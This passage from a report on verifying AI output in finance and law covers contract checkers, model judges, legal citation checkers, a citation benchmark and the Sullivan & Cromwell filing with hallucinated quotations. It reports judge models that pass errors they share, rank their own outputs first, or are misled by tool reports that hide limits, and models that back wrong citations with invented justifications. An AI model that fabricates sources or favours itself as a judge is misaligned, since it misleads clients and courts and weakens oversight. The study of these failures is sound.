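Contracts gave no advantage on missing inputs. Even the plain program usually declined to answer, and VerifiQuant's 10% comes from the two questions with a declared default. Contracts helped with implausible values and unsettled conventions. In one question, the researchers changed a share's opening price from $150 to $2.50 and left the closing price at $165. Both programs reported a weekly gain of 6,500%, while VerifiQuant stopped because its contract limits price changes to 200%.

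Most of this gain does not require running the checks as code. When a language model read the contract's conditions in separate stages and judged them itself, it gave a numerical answer to 8.8% of the altered questions, about the same as VerifiQuant. But it answered fewer clean questions, mainly because some of the programs it wrote failed to run.

On clean questions, both programs did better than VerifiQuant. The table also shows results for questions that needed a formula family not in the library, which covered only 50.

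| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 clean questions: plain program | 242 | 6 | 2 |
| 250 clean questions: prompted program | 230 | 2 | 18 |
| 250 clean questions: VerifiQuant | 203 | 7 | 40 |
| 199 questions outside the library: plain program | 189 | 9 | 1 |
| 199 questions outside the library: VerifiQuant | 14 | 8 | 177 |

On questions its library did not cover, VerifiQuant declined 176 more than the plain program but gave only one fewer wrong answer. More than a third of its answers were wrong, usually because it had applied a contract for a similar formula. A refusal on these questions means that VerifiQuant found no approved method, which may matter to a firm that must document its methods, but it is weak evidence of whether the plain program would have been right.

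Whether the contracts are worth using depends on how often people ask faulty questions. This comparison uses the earlier prices of $20 for a review and $1,000 for a missed error, and assumes a reviewer resolves every declined question. VerifiQuant then costs less than the plain program once about 2% of questions have faults like those in the test, and less than the prompted program once about 11% do. These break-even points are rough because they depend on counts of only 2 to 7 wrong answers on clean questions.

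A further test used 80 questions that did not come from the library. Five annotators with financial training judged that 46 of them should not be answered with a number. VerifiQuant gave a number for 4 of these and the prompted program for 6, a difference that chance could easily explain. VerifiQuant answered 7 of the 34 answerable questions and got one wrong, while the prompted program answered 22, all correctly. VerifiQuant found no suitable contract for most of the 27 it left unanswered.

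Developers can also train the answering model to refuse. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model used at more than 40 institutions. Unanswerable questions made up 22% of its training examples, and this training raised its refusal rate from 4.3% to 12%, compared with 20.2% for GPT-4.1. A firm cannot tell from these rates which model is safer without knowing which refusals were justified.

### Language models as reviewers

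A simpler design gives the document to a language model and asks it to find the errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 planted errors. The table shows the errors found and wrong flags raised per 100 planted errors, calculated from the paper's results. For comparison, two second-year finance students checked 100 of the documents.

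| Errors found / wrong flags | GPT-4o | Qwen3-14B | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, such as a date of 30 February | 79 / 122 | 50 / 44 | 61 / 12 |
| Financial knowledge, such as a misused term | 52 / 69 | 33 / 29 | 45 / 8 |
| Reasoning, such as text that contradicts a table | 57 / 144 | 23 / 33 | 44 / 8 |

GPT-4o found more reasoning errors than the students but raised 18 times as many wrong flags. It found 90% of wrong units, 80% of contradictory dates and 27% of wrong legal references. It found only 22% of calculation errors and raised about 15 wrong flags for each one it found, which is a strong reason to leave arithmetic to ordinary code.

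A flag counted as right only if it identified both the sentence and the type of error, so some flags on real errors were counted as wrong because they gave the wrong type. GPT-4o also wrote and screened the planted errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

The models are also old. He and colleagues ran the GPT models on the main set in May 2025. On a small English set of 56 documents, the newer GPT-5 found 50% of the errors with a precision of 57%. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's overall F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 27% to 43%, and further training on planted errors raised it to 54%. Long documents remained difficult, and the best F1 fell from about 60% on short industry reports to 10% on bond prospectuses. *PHANTOM*, a test set for unsupported answers about long financial documents, also found that models without special training had severe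 difficulty.

A firm planning to use such a reviewer also needs to know how it behaves on documents without errors. *FinVerBench* (2026) includes clean financial statements to test this, alongside statements with planted errors of controlled size.

### Judges that share the writer's mistake

A judge model is least useful when it would have made the same mistake as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own provider. Judges also rejected correct answers to questions they got wrong, which made stronger models look worse. A firm that uses a small, cheap model to check a large one should therefore expect many false alarms, as well as missed errors where both models would make the same mistake.

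Using a judge from another company helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for scoring and found that errors overlapped across both kinds and across vendors. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

Agreement between judges can be misleading too. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) had four judges score the same 104 outputs, which included bond terms and company profiles. The rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated at 0.94, while those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.03. GPT-5.5 ranked its own outputs first. All four judges ranked Llama 3.3 70B last, so they could identify a clearly weaker model, but the order of the top three models depended on the judge. Ahuja had no human scores to show which judge was right.

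### False alarms and missed errors by cause

When the search step misses the right page, it usually causes a false alarm. FinGround marks the claim as unverifiable and searches again, and VeriFin abstains. But a failed search can also lead to missed errors. In the analyst trial, 56% of the 27 errors that FinGround missed were in calculations whose inputs were not in the retrieved passages.

Finding the wrong page is more dangerous, because the answer's figures can still match that page. Guan and colleagues describe an agent that used Walmart's total pretax income instead of its income from continuing operations. The agent reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. A check that only looked for the agent's figures in the table it used would have passed them.

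A model judge can also accept a claim because it matches what the model learned in training, even when the source doesn't contain it. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that models have trouble flagging statements that are true but absent from the source. A judge could therefore fail to flag the remark about freight costs.

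If a filing is wrong, any check against it will pass an output that copies the error and flag one that gives the true figure. Detecting false filings is a separate task, which *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested using filings from US enforcement cases and the companies' later corrections. It found that models built for reasoning were not consistently better at this.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested whether judges would accept false answers based on misleading reports. Software reported results to an agent in wording that hid their limits, and two judges each assessed 46 selected false answers that followed from those reports. When asked whether the report supported the answer, the judges accepted it in 88 of 92 verdicts. Asking instead whether the answer was correct made no real difference, with 90 acceptances. Adding the missing facts but still asking only about support reduced acceptances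 to 56, and making both changes reduced them to zero. A firm can apply this by giving the judge data from outside the retrieved passage, such as the tagged figures in a later filing.

A library that is too small produces mostly false alarms, as VerifiQuant's 177 refusals show. VerifiQuant refused 24 answerable questions from outside the library's source material for lack of a contract, but 7 of them had a suitable contract that the search had ranked too low. Adding contracts reduces refusals but creates more chances to pick a similar but wrong formula. As Ko and colleagues expanded the library from 10% to 75% of the formula families, the share of wrong answers to questions still outside it rose unevenly from 2.2% to 4.8%. The system misses these errors and logs each one as having passed a contract's checks.

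## Software that checks citations in legal documents

In court papers, lawyers cite earlier decisions to support the rules of law they state. Software can check a citation against the decision it refers to, much as FinGround checks a figure against a financial filing.

American citations follow a fixed form. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. The brackets give the court and the year. A language model can write a citation in this form for a case that doesn't exist, so a checker needs a database of real decisions. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models for case citations without giving them access to a database. On the tasks that most required finding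 a case, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time.

Software with access to a case database can check whether a cited case exists, whether the quoted words appear in the court's opinion (its written decision), and whether the opinion supports the lawyer's point. The first check requires only an index of cases, the second requires the full text of the opinion, and the third requires both the full text and some legal judgement.

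### Five ways a citation can be wrong

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five types. The examples come from court filings, except for the example of a wrong page, which they made up.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case |
| Name and number do not match | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
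| Wrong page | The citation points to page 511 of the right case instead of page 514 |
| Misquotation | A filing quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation, in words the decision does not contain |
| Misrepresentation | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamation that the decision never discusses |

In a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the same researchers point out that a database lookup can find the first two types, but finding the other three requires the text of the opinion.

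### Court filings with false citations

Accounts differ on whether fabricated citations in legal filings are becoming more common. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations by combining their own search with public trackers, and they report that the number is rising from year to year. Damien Charlotin, who maintains a public database of such cases, sees a recent decline. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November.

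Both accounts can be right, because 2026 has already produced more cases than all earlier years together (1,390 of the 2,334 in Charlotin's database), even though each quarter had fewer than the one before. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than eight weeks. These counts miss errors that nobody noticed. On 28 October, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) recorded the hundredth suspected or confirmed case in Britain, where Charlotin's coverage is thinner than in the United States.

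Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline. Liu and colleagues had found no steady improvement when they gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of citations that did not exist or had the wrong name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The test used the default models for free users and ended in late 2025, so it doesn't rule out an improvement in 2026 or in the paid tools that law firms use. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

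Another possible reason for the decline is that the errors have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February opinion in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem now often appears as "false quotes or statements of la[w]". A judge's clerk can detect an invented case with one search, but has to read a real opinion to detect a false account of it.

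On balance, Charlotin does not think the number of cases is large. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* gives a rate of about one documented error per 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023, though Clio warns that the true number is almost certainly higher. The rate is also per lawsuit, and most of those lawsuits probably involved no AI drafting, so it is a poor guide to the share of false citations in model-written drafts.

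### Three citation checkers on sale

LawDroid's CiteCheck AI makes only the first of the three checks. It extracts the citations from a document and looks them up in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. It accepts a citation if the case name in the document is at least 80% similar to the name in the database.

The journalist Bob Ambrogi tried it for LawNext. He uploaded the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The tool marked all the invented cases as invalid. It also caught the fake citations that Ambrogi had added to an old brief of his own. (A brief is a written argument to a court.)

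But the tool also flagged several genuine citations in Ambrogi's brief. One was *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*. The database spells out "United States Department of Justice", which made the names only 71.7% similar. A threshold of 70% would have passed this citation, but it would also pass more citations whose name and number belong to different cases. Expanding standard abbreviations before comparing the names seems better because it removes this kind of false alarm without loosening the test. It would still miss some short forms, such as "FOP Lodge No. 89" in one of Liu and colleagues' example briefs, which the database lists as "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89".

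BriefCatch's RealityCheck checks citations in two steps, according to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026). It first compares the volume, court and case name with legal databases, without using AI. Then, with help from AI, it looks for the quotation in the opinion and assesses whether the opinion supports the point. It labels each citation green, yellow or red and explains the label.

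BriefCatch tested RealityCheck on the brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, for which the Fifth Circuit had sanctioned a lawyer $2,500. CFOtech Australia reports that the tool found seven errors the court had not mentioned. The company ran this test itself, on a single brief already known to contain errors, so the result does not show how often the tool flags correct citations. BriefCatch tells users on its help page, *Verify*, that the results do not replace reading the source.

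Clearbrief works inside Microsoft Word. According to LawNext, it checks quotations, scores how well the cited source supports each sentence, and flags low scores. Some citations use case numbers found only in Westlaw, a paid database, so Clearbrief matches these to its own case databases. If it still can't display the case, the user can upload a copy. Clearbrief's Cite Check Report records how the firm's staff dealt with each flag, including their reasons for ignoring any. The report resembles the log in Lonkar's scheme and gives the partner who signs the filing a record of the review. Human review can also fail, as it did at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

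Clearbrief says on its website that its checking software offers "100% certainty" because this type of AI cannot hallucinate. Software that generates no text cannot invent a case, but it can still give a high support score to an opinion that discusses the right topic without supporting the point it is cited for.

Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* describes these three products and four others for lawyers choosing a checker, but gives no accuracy figures. Ambrogi tested one product independently of its vendor, but on only two documents. A firm that wants to know a product's recall and false-alarm rate would have to measure them itself, for example by planting errors in old briefs it has already checked.

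### Real cases cited for things they do not say

A model connected to a legal database invents fewer cases, but it can still misstate what a real case decided. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in early commercial research tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

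*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) summarizes the results: the legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, although their makers had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. The questions were deliberately hard. A summary by Stanford HAI, a university institute, lists questions about recent changes in the law and questions built on a false premise, as well as simpler ones. Rates in daily work may therefore have been lower, and the tools have changed since. The risk remains, however, and *Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

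### A benchmark with 1,107 errors

Liu and colleagues built a test set to measure how well AI systems find such errors. It has 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them wrong. The first 1,000 texts are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used language models. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a case decided, taken from an earlier study. The researchers checked these statements against Westlaw and found 42 correct.

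The planted errors differ in difficulty from those in real filings. The planted citations to non-existent cases name law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a checker could reject them from their form alone. Invented citations in real filings often name a genuine series. The planted misquotations change only one or two words to synonyms, which makes them harder to spot than a wholly invented sentence.

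The researchers tested five models as agents, meaning each model chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. The agent chooses from eight actions: looking up a citation on CourtListener, searching CourtListener by keyword, searching the web, fetching an opinion, searching within it, reading selected lines, taking notes or reasoning without searching. It also keeps a record of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the record after each action. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

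One excerpt cited the Supreme Court case *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, at pages 608–09 of volume 130 of a law report, for two quoted phrases. The agent first looked up page 608 and found nothing because the case starts on page 599. It then looked up page 599, fetched the opinion and confirmed both quotations. This copy had no page numbers, so the page reference remained pending. At step 28, a web search found other documents that gave page numbers for the case. The agent still could not confirm the reference, but it correctly did not flag it.

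The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives results on the 390 texts kept for testing.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Recall: non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall: name and number do not match | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
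| Recall: wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Recall: misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall: misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

GPT-5 finds more errors than Claude Code, but three of its five flags are false alarms. Three quarters of Claude Code's flags are right, but it misses more than a third of the errors. The two systems use different models, software and instructions, so a firm can't change a threshold in one to get the other's balance of missed errors and false alarms.

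Access to search greatly improved GPT-5's recall, which was only 58.2% when it judged the excerpts without tools. Its precision was 36.9% without tools and barely changed with them. Gemini's precision fell from 25.3% without tools to 16.9% with them.

Some flags counted as false alarms were real errors by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. For example, the GPT-5 agent found that one brief cited volume 216 of a law report where the case is in volume 276. The researchers corrected the answer key for the clear mistakes they found, but they checked only GPT-5's flags for non-existent cases, mismatched names and misquotations. Other real errors, especially wrong page numbers, may still count as false alarms, which would make the reported precision too low.

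### Genuine cases missing from the free database

CourtListener does not contain every case, and it cannot always match the numbers that Westlaw and its competitor Lexis assign to decisions. Of 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs the researchers collected, 2,854 returned no result. A checker that treats every failed lookup as an error would raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 genuine citations. CiteCheck AI did this in Ambrogi's trial, giving genuine citations that had only a Westlaw number the same message as the ones he had invented.

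The test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 flagged fewer than Gemini because it checked other sources. When CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, the agent searched the web and found a court document that cited the same case with the same number. It found nothing on Google Scholar, but correctly treated this as a gap in coverage.

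A second document with the same citation is only moderate evidence that the citation is correct, since lawyers can copy a false citation from each other. Claude Code tended to search for the opinion itself. This can confirm that the case exists and what it decided, but not that the Westlaw or Lexis number is right.

These gaps explain only a small part of GPT-5's false alarms. Its precision and recall imply roughly 385 false alarms on the test set, but it flagged only 33 of the missing citations. Even if each led to two or three flags, most of the false alarms must have had another cause. Gemini raised about 1,000 false alarms and flagged only 87 of the missing citations, although Liu and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the weaker models' false alarms to the gaps.

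A checker can avoid some of these false accusations by using a third verdict. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) records a legal citation as "unverifiable", instead of fabricated, when CourtListener has no match. A lawyer then knows to look for the case on Westlaw first, but someone still has to do that check. Of the 132 missing citations, GPT-5 flagged 33, left another 33 pending and never checked about 15. If a firm sent all of these to a person, reviews would rise from 33 to about 81.

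Wider access to databases would reduce the work of checking citations. Liu and colleagues point to Canada, where the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, a firm with a Westlaw or Lexis subscription can run a similar search, but people who represent themselves in court usually cannot.

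### Checks that ran out of steps

The paper's percentages imply that GPT-5 missed 49 of the 314 errors in the test set: 25 wrong pages, 22 misrepresentations and 2 misquotations. About 18 of these misses occurred because the agent reached its 30-step limit before verifying the citation. It reached that limit on 29.5% of the texts.

The agent wasted many steps. In 39.7% of runs, it looked up the same citation more than once, and in 26.4% it repeated an identical search within an opinion. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched again in slightly different words, found nothing and became less certain of a result it had already confirmed. Storing earlier results could prevent exact repeats. Claude Code made fewer exact repeats (7.4% of its calls), but 21.5% of its CourtListener calls were invalid because it guessed how to use the database.

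Another 15 or so misses were reliability failures, in which the agent stopped before checking every citation, overlooked text that belonged to a citation, or gave its answer in the wrong format.

The benchmark counts only flagged passages, so a citation that the agent never finished checking counts as released, just like one that it checked and wrongly accepted. A law firm could instead send all pending citations to a person, since the agent's record already lists them. This would catch some of the 18 errors without any improvement in the model, but people would also have to review more correct citations.

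The limit would matter more for whole briefs. Texts in the benchmark have about 3.5 citations on average, and GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per text, or more than 4 per citation. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, which has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations, would take more than 4,000 steps. Liu and colleagues did not test full briefs, but they expect wasted steps and unreliable behaviour to get worse in them.

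### Judging support with the page in hand

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on wrong pages mainly to missing page numbers. Of the opinions their agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. But GPT-5 missed 47% of the wrong pages, so missing page numbers may not fully explain the results.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page so that access to it was not a problem. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma left some citations unchanged, substituted a different case in others, and changed only the page number in the rest. Fourteen model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the substitutions with an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs.

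The models often accepted a page because it was about the right topic. In one example, a court opinion cited page 371 of a decision about Donald Trump's casinos for the principle that statements must be read in context. The right page was 364, but GPT-5 accepted the citation to page 371, which describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City, and supported its verdict with a sentence that does not appear on that page. About two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with a similar invented justification. A reviewer should therefore see the text of the cited page, as in Lonkar's evidence packet, not only the model's explanation.

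Verma then tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows the results for wrong pages in court opinions.

| | Recall, standard prompt | False-alarm rate, standard prompt | Recall, strict prompt | False-alarm rate, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
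| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

Verma concludes that the strict prompt makes models more suspicious of all citations rather than better at telling good ones from bad. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate tripled. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because the share of errors it found rose by 15 percentage points while its false-alarm rate rose by only one point.

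Ordinary code could find many of these errors. Most of the test citations with a wrong page included a quotation, and in 92% of the cases that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A text search would catch these cases if it allowed for differences such as hyphens and the square brackets that lawyers use to mark changes. The model would then need to judge whether the cited page supports the claim only when there is no quotation or when the search finds the quoted words.

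The answer key has some errors. Three legal analysts reviewed 23 citations from each source and agreed with the key 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A changed page can also support the point by chance, so true recall may be somewhat higher than measured.

### One thousand citations, twenty of them false

In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of the citations are wrong. Suppose instead that a law firm checks a set of documents in which 2% are false, a rate within the range the researchers found for ChatGPT models since GPT-4o. Precision will be much lower, as it is for any filter when errors are rarer. The paper does not report false-alarm rates, but precision, recall and the share of errors give a rough estimate:

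false-alarm rate = recall × (wrong citations / correct citations) × (1 − precision) / precision

For GPT-5, this is 0.844 × (1,107 / 3,392) × (0.592 / 0.408), or about 40%. For Claude Code, it is about 6%.

| Per 1,000 citations, 20 of them false | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 17 | 13 |
| Errors missed | 3 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 390 | about 63 |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |

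The estimate assumes one flag per citation and the same mix of error types as in the benchmark. But a checker can flag the case name, page and quotation of one citation separately, so fewer than 390 correct citations may need review. Verma measured a false-alarm rate of only 11.6% for GPT-5 on court opinions, though on an easier task in which the model already had the right text.

GPT-5's additional flags find errors more efficiently than random selection would. A firm that added randomly chosen citations to Claude Code's flags would have to flag about 61% of the correct citations to reach the same recall. But at the earlier price of $20 a review, reviewing GPT-5's flags costs about $6,700 more than reviewing Claude Code's and finds 4.3 more errors on average, or roughly $1,500 per additional error. Reviewing all the citations that GPT-5 does not flag would cost another $11,800 and find the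 last 3 errors, at about $3,800 each.

By these figures, Claude Code is the cheapest choice if a missed error costs $1,000, and reading everything is cheapest if a missed error costs more than about $3,800. The $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher* is between these amounts, but LawNext mentions another lawyer who had to pay $85,000 in sanctions and fees. Lawyers also have a professional duty to verify what they cite. If a firm already has someone read every cited case, it can use the flags to decide which citations get a second reader. That reader would check about 76 citations in 1,000 with Claude Code's flags, and about 410 with GPT-5's.

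## When the human reviewer misses the error: the Sullivan and Cromwell filing

A flag prevents harm only if the person who reads the flagged item recognizes the error. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court document with false quotations and citations, although it had strict rules for checking AI output and a separate process for reviewing citations. The opposing lawyers found the errors.

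### The emergency motion

The case concerns Prince Global Holdings and 29 affiliated companies in the British Virgin Islands. US authorities link them to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of investment fraud and forced labour. A court there had appointed liquidators to take control of the companies, and Sullivan & Cromwell represented the liquidators in a New York bankruptcy court. On 9 April, the firm filed an emergency motion to protect the companies' US assets and let the liquidators demand information in the United States.

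Boies Schiller Flexner, a law firm acting for opponents of the liquidators, pointed out errors in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of them on the evening of Thursday 16 April. On Saturday he wrote to the judge to apologize and say that a corrected motion would follow later that day.

In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies. Before they could use AI tools, lawyers had to complete two training modules that taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also required them to check every citation independently. The firm's general citation review missed the AI errors, along with other errors that seem to have come wholly or partly from manual work. Dietderich did not name the AI tool or explain who had reviewed the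 citations or how.

### Forty-two corrections in six documents

A schedule attached to the letter lists the corrections in 42 entries. Of these, 21 concern the motion, and the other 21 correct five further documents, in which the firm found no AI-related errors. Some entries fix several mistakes, so the number of entries is not an exact count of errors. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports 42 inaccuracies in the motion, but that is the number of entries for all six documents.

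The entries for the motion range from trivial to serious:

| In the original motion | In the correction |
|---|---|
| Capital letters in a quotation from *Innua Canada* | Lower-case letters |
| Page references to *BYJU's Alpha* in four paragraphs | Different pages in all four |
| *Soundview Elite*, volume 503, dated 2014 | *Soundview Elite*, volume 543, dated 2016 |
| *Team Systems*, quoted as saying that conduct "obscured the disposition of estate assets" | Different quoted words, from a different page |
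| A claim that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis" | Claim deleted |

A number of the errors were seemingly invented passages attributed to real cases, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says*, which carries a New York Times report. Even a reviewer who knows the case can miss such an error. The faulty citation to the 2016 *Soundview* decision could have seemed plausible because the decision helped the liquidators. The judge later cited it in their favour.

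The opposing lawyers had a strong reason to check the claim about section 1519(b). The motion was for the court to act ex parte (without hearing the other side), before their clients could respond. They objected that nothing in the Code permits this.

Boies Schiller's lawyers had been less successful in checking a filing from their own side. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that they apologized earlier in 2026 for AI errors in a lawsuit against Amazon. A lawyer at another firm on the same side had used the AI, and Boies Schiller's lawyers failed to catch the errors. Their incentives may have made the difference, since an opponent gains from finding a false citation while a colleague has to doubt a teammate's work, often just before a deadline, but two cases are too few to establish this. A firm could easily ask one reviewer to read a draft as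 the other side would.

### After the letter

Chief Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on 23 April in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, which does not mention the AI errors or any sanction. Sullivan & Cromwell was still the liquidators' counsel in June, when the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York recognized the liquidation in *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings*. The headlines and summaries in Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026), which run to 22 June, mention no sanction.

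The clearest consequences of the errors were a public apology and a second review of every filing in the case. Joe Patrice argues in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* that the errors also delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks, but this is hard to establish because their opponents contested the motion on many other grounds that the court had to consider anyway.

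Sullivan & Cromwell did not report using any software that scored or flagged the draft, so this is a case of unaided review. The reviewers' catch rate, meaning the share of errors they recognized, can't be calculated because nobody outside the firm knows how many errors they corrected before filing. Nor does anyone outside the firm know whether they opened the cited decisions.

The case counts against relying on policy alone. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that accountants tend to treat hallucinations as a governance problem first and a technical one second, with human review as an essential part of the solution. Sullivan & Cromwell had that governance, including tracked training and a written duty to verify. Half of the schedule's entries are in documents that the firm believes had no AI errors, which also suggests that a filter should cover the whole filing.

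### Complacency in banks and finance firms

Patrice suspects that lawyers take a "slightly lighter red pen" to AI-written drafts. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about a similar problem called automation complacency, in which workers overlook a model's mistakes because it is usually right.

A survey published in September 2026 suggests that many errors get past review in finance. Macabacus, which sells software for preparing financial models and presentations, surveyed its own users. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had. Of the 62%, 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed", which would be about 29% of all respondents.

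These figures don't fully support Randall's headline. The respondents were individuals, not firms, many were guessing, and some of the errors may have stayed inside the company. Randall does not give the number of replies, and Macabacus has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey is better evidence of how little finance staff trust their own checks than of how often errors leave the company.

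In the survey, 85% of respondents already spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client. Among analysts and associates, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Randall sees this gap as a weakness that lets errors through, but senior staff are usually the reviewers, and a reviewer who trusts a draft less than its author does has more reason to read it closely.

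### How flags change what people read

A flag can direct a reviewer's attention to an error, but it can also change how carefully the reviewer reads everything else. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with a language model's help. The experiment compared signals of the model's uncertainty about single tokens, about the relations stated in the answer, and about the whole answer.

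Signals on single tokens made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at detecting errors. This may be because marking a few doubtful words makes the unmarked ones look safe. Signals on relations did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. Signals on relations and on whole answers both lowered people's confidence in their final answers.

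A filter that flags single claims, as FinGround does, is probably closest to the signals on relations. A reviewer may rely on the flag instead of opening the filing or the court decision. A warning on the whole answer seems safer in this respect, but lower confidence alone does not correct an error.

Reviewers who see many false alarms learn to expect that a flagged answer is correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 40 errors, the filter flags 32 wrong answers and 96 correct ones, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag would be right three times out of four. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 36 of the errors and 192 correct answers. If reviewers recognize 70% of the flagged errors at either threshold, they catch about 25 instead of 22. But if the additional false alarms push their catch rate below 62%, they catch fewer errors than before, even though the firm pays for 100 more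 reviews.

**Unflagged items.** In a law firm, someone should read every citation whether or not the software flags it. Suppose a lawyer working without flags finds 60% of false citations. With flags, the same lawyer reads more carefully where the software points and less carefully elsewhere, finding 80% of the flagged errors and 20% of the others. The share found is then

recall × 0.80 + (1 − recall) × 0.20

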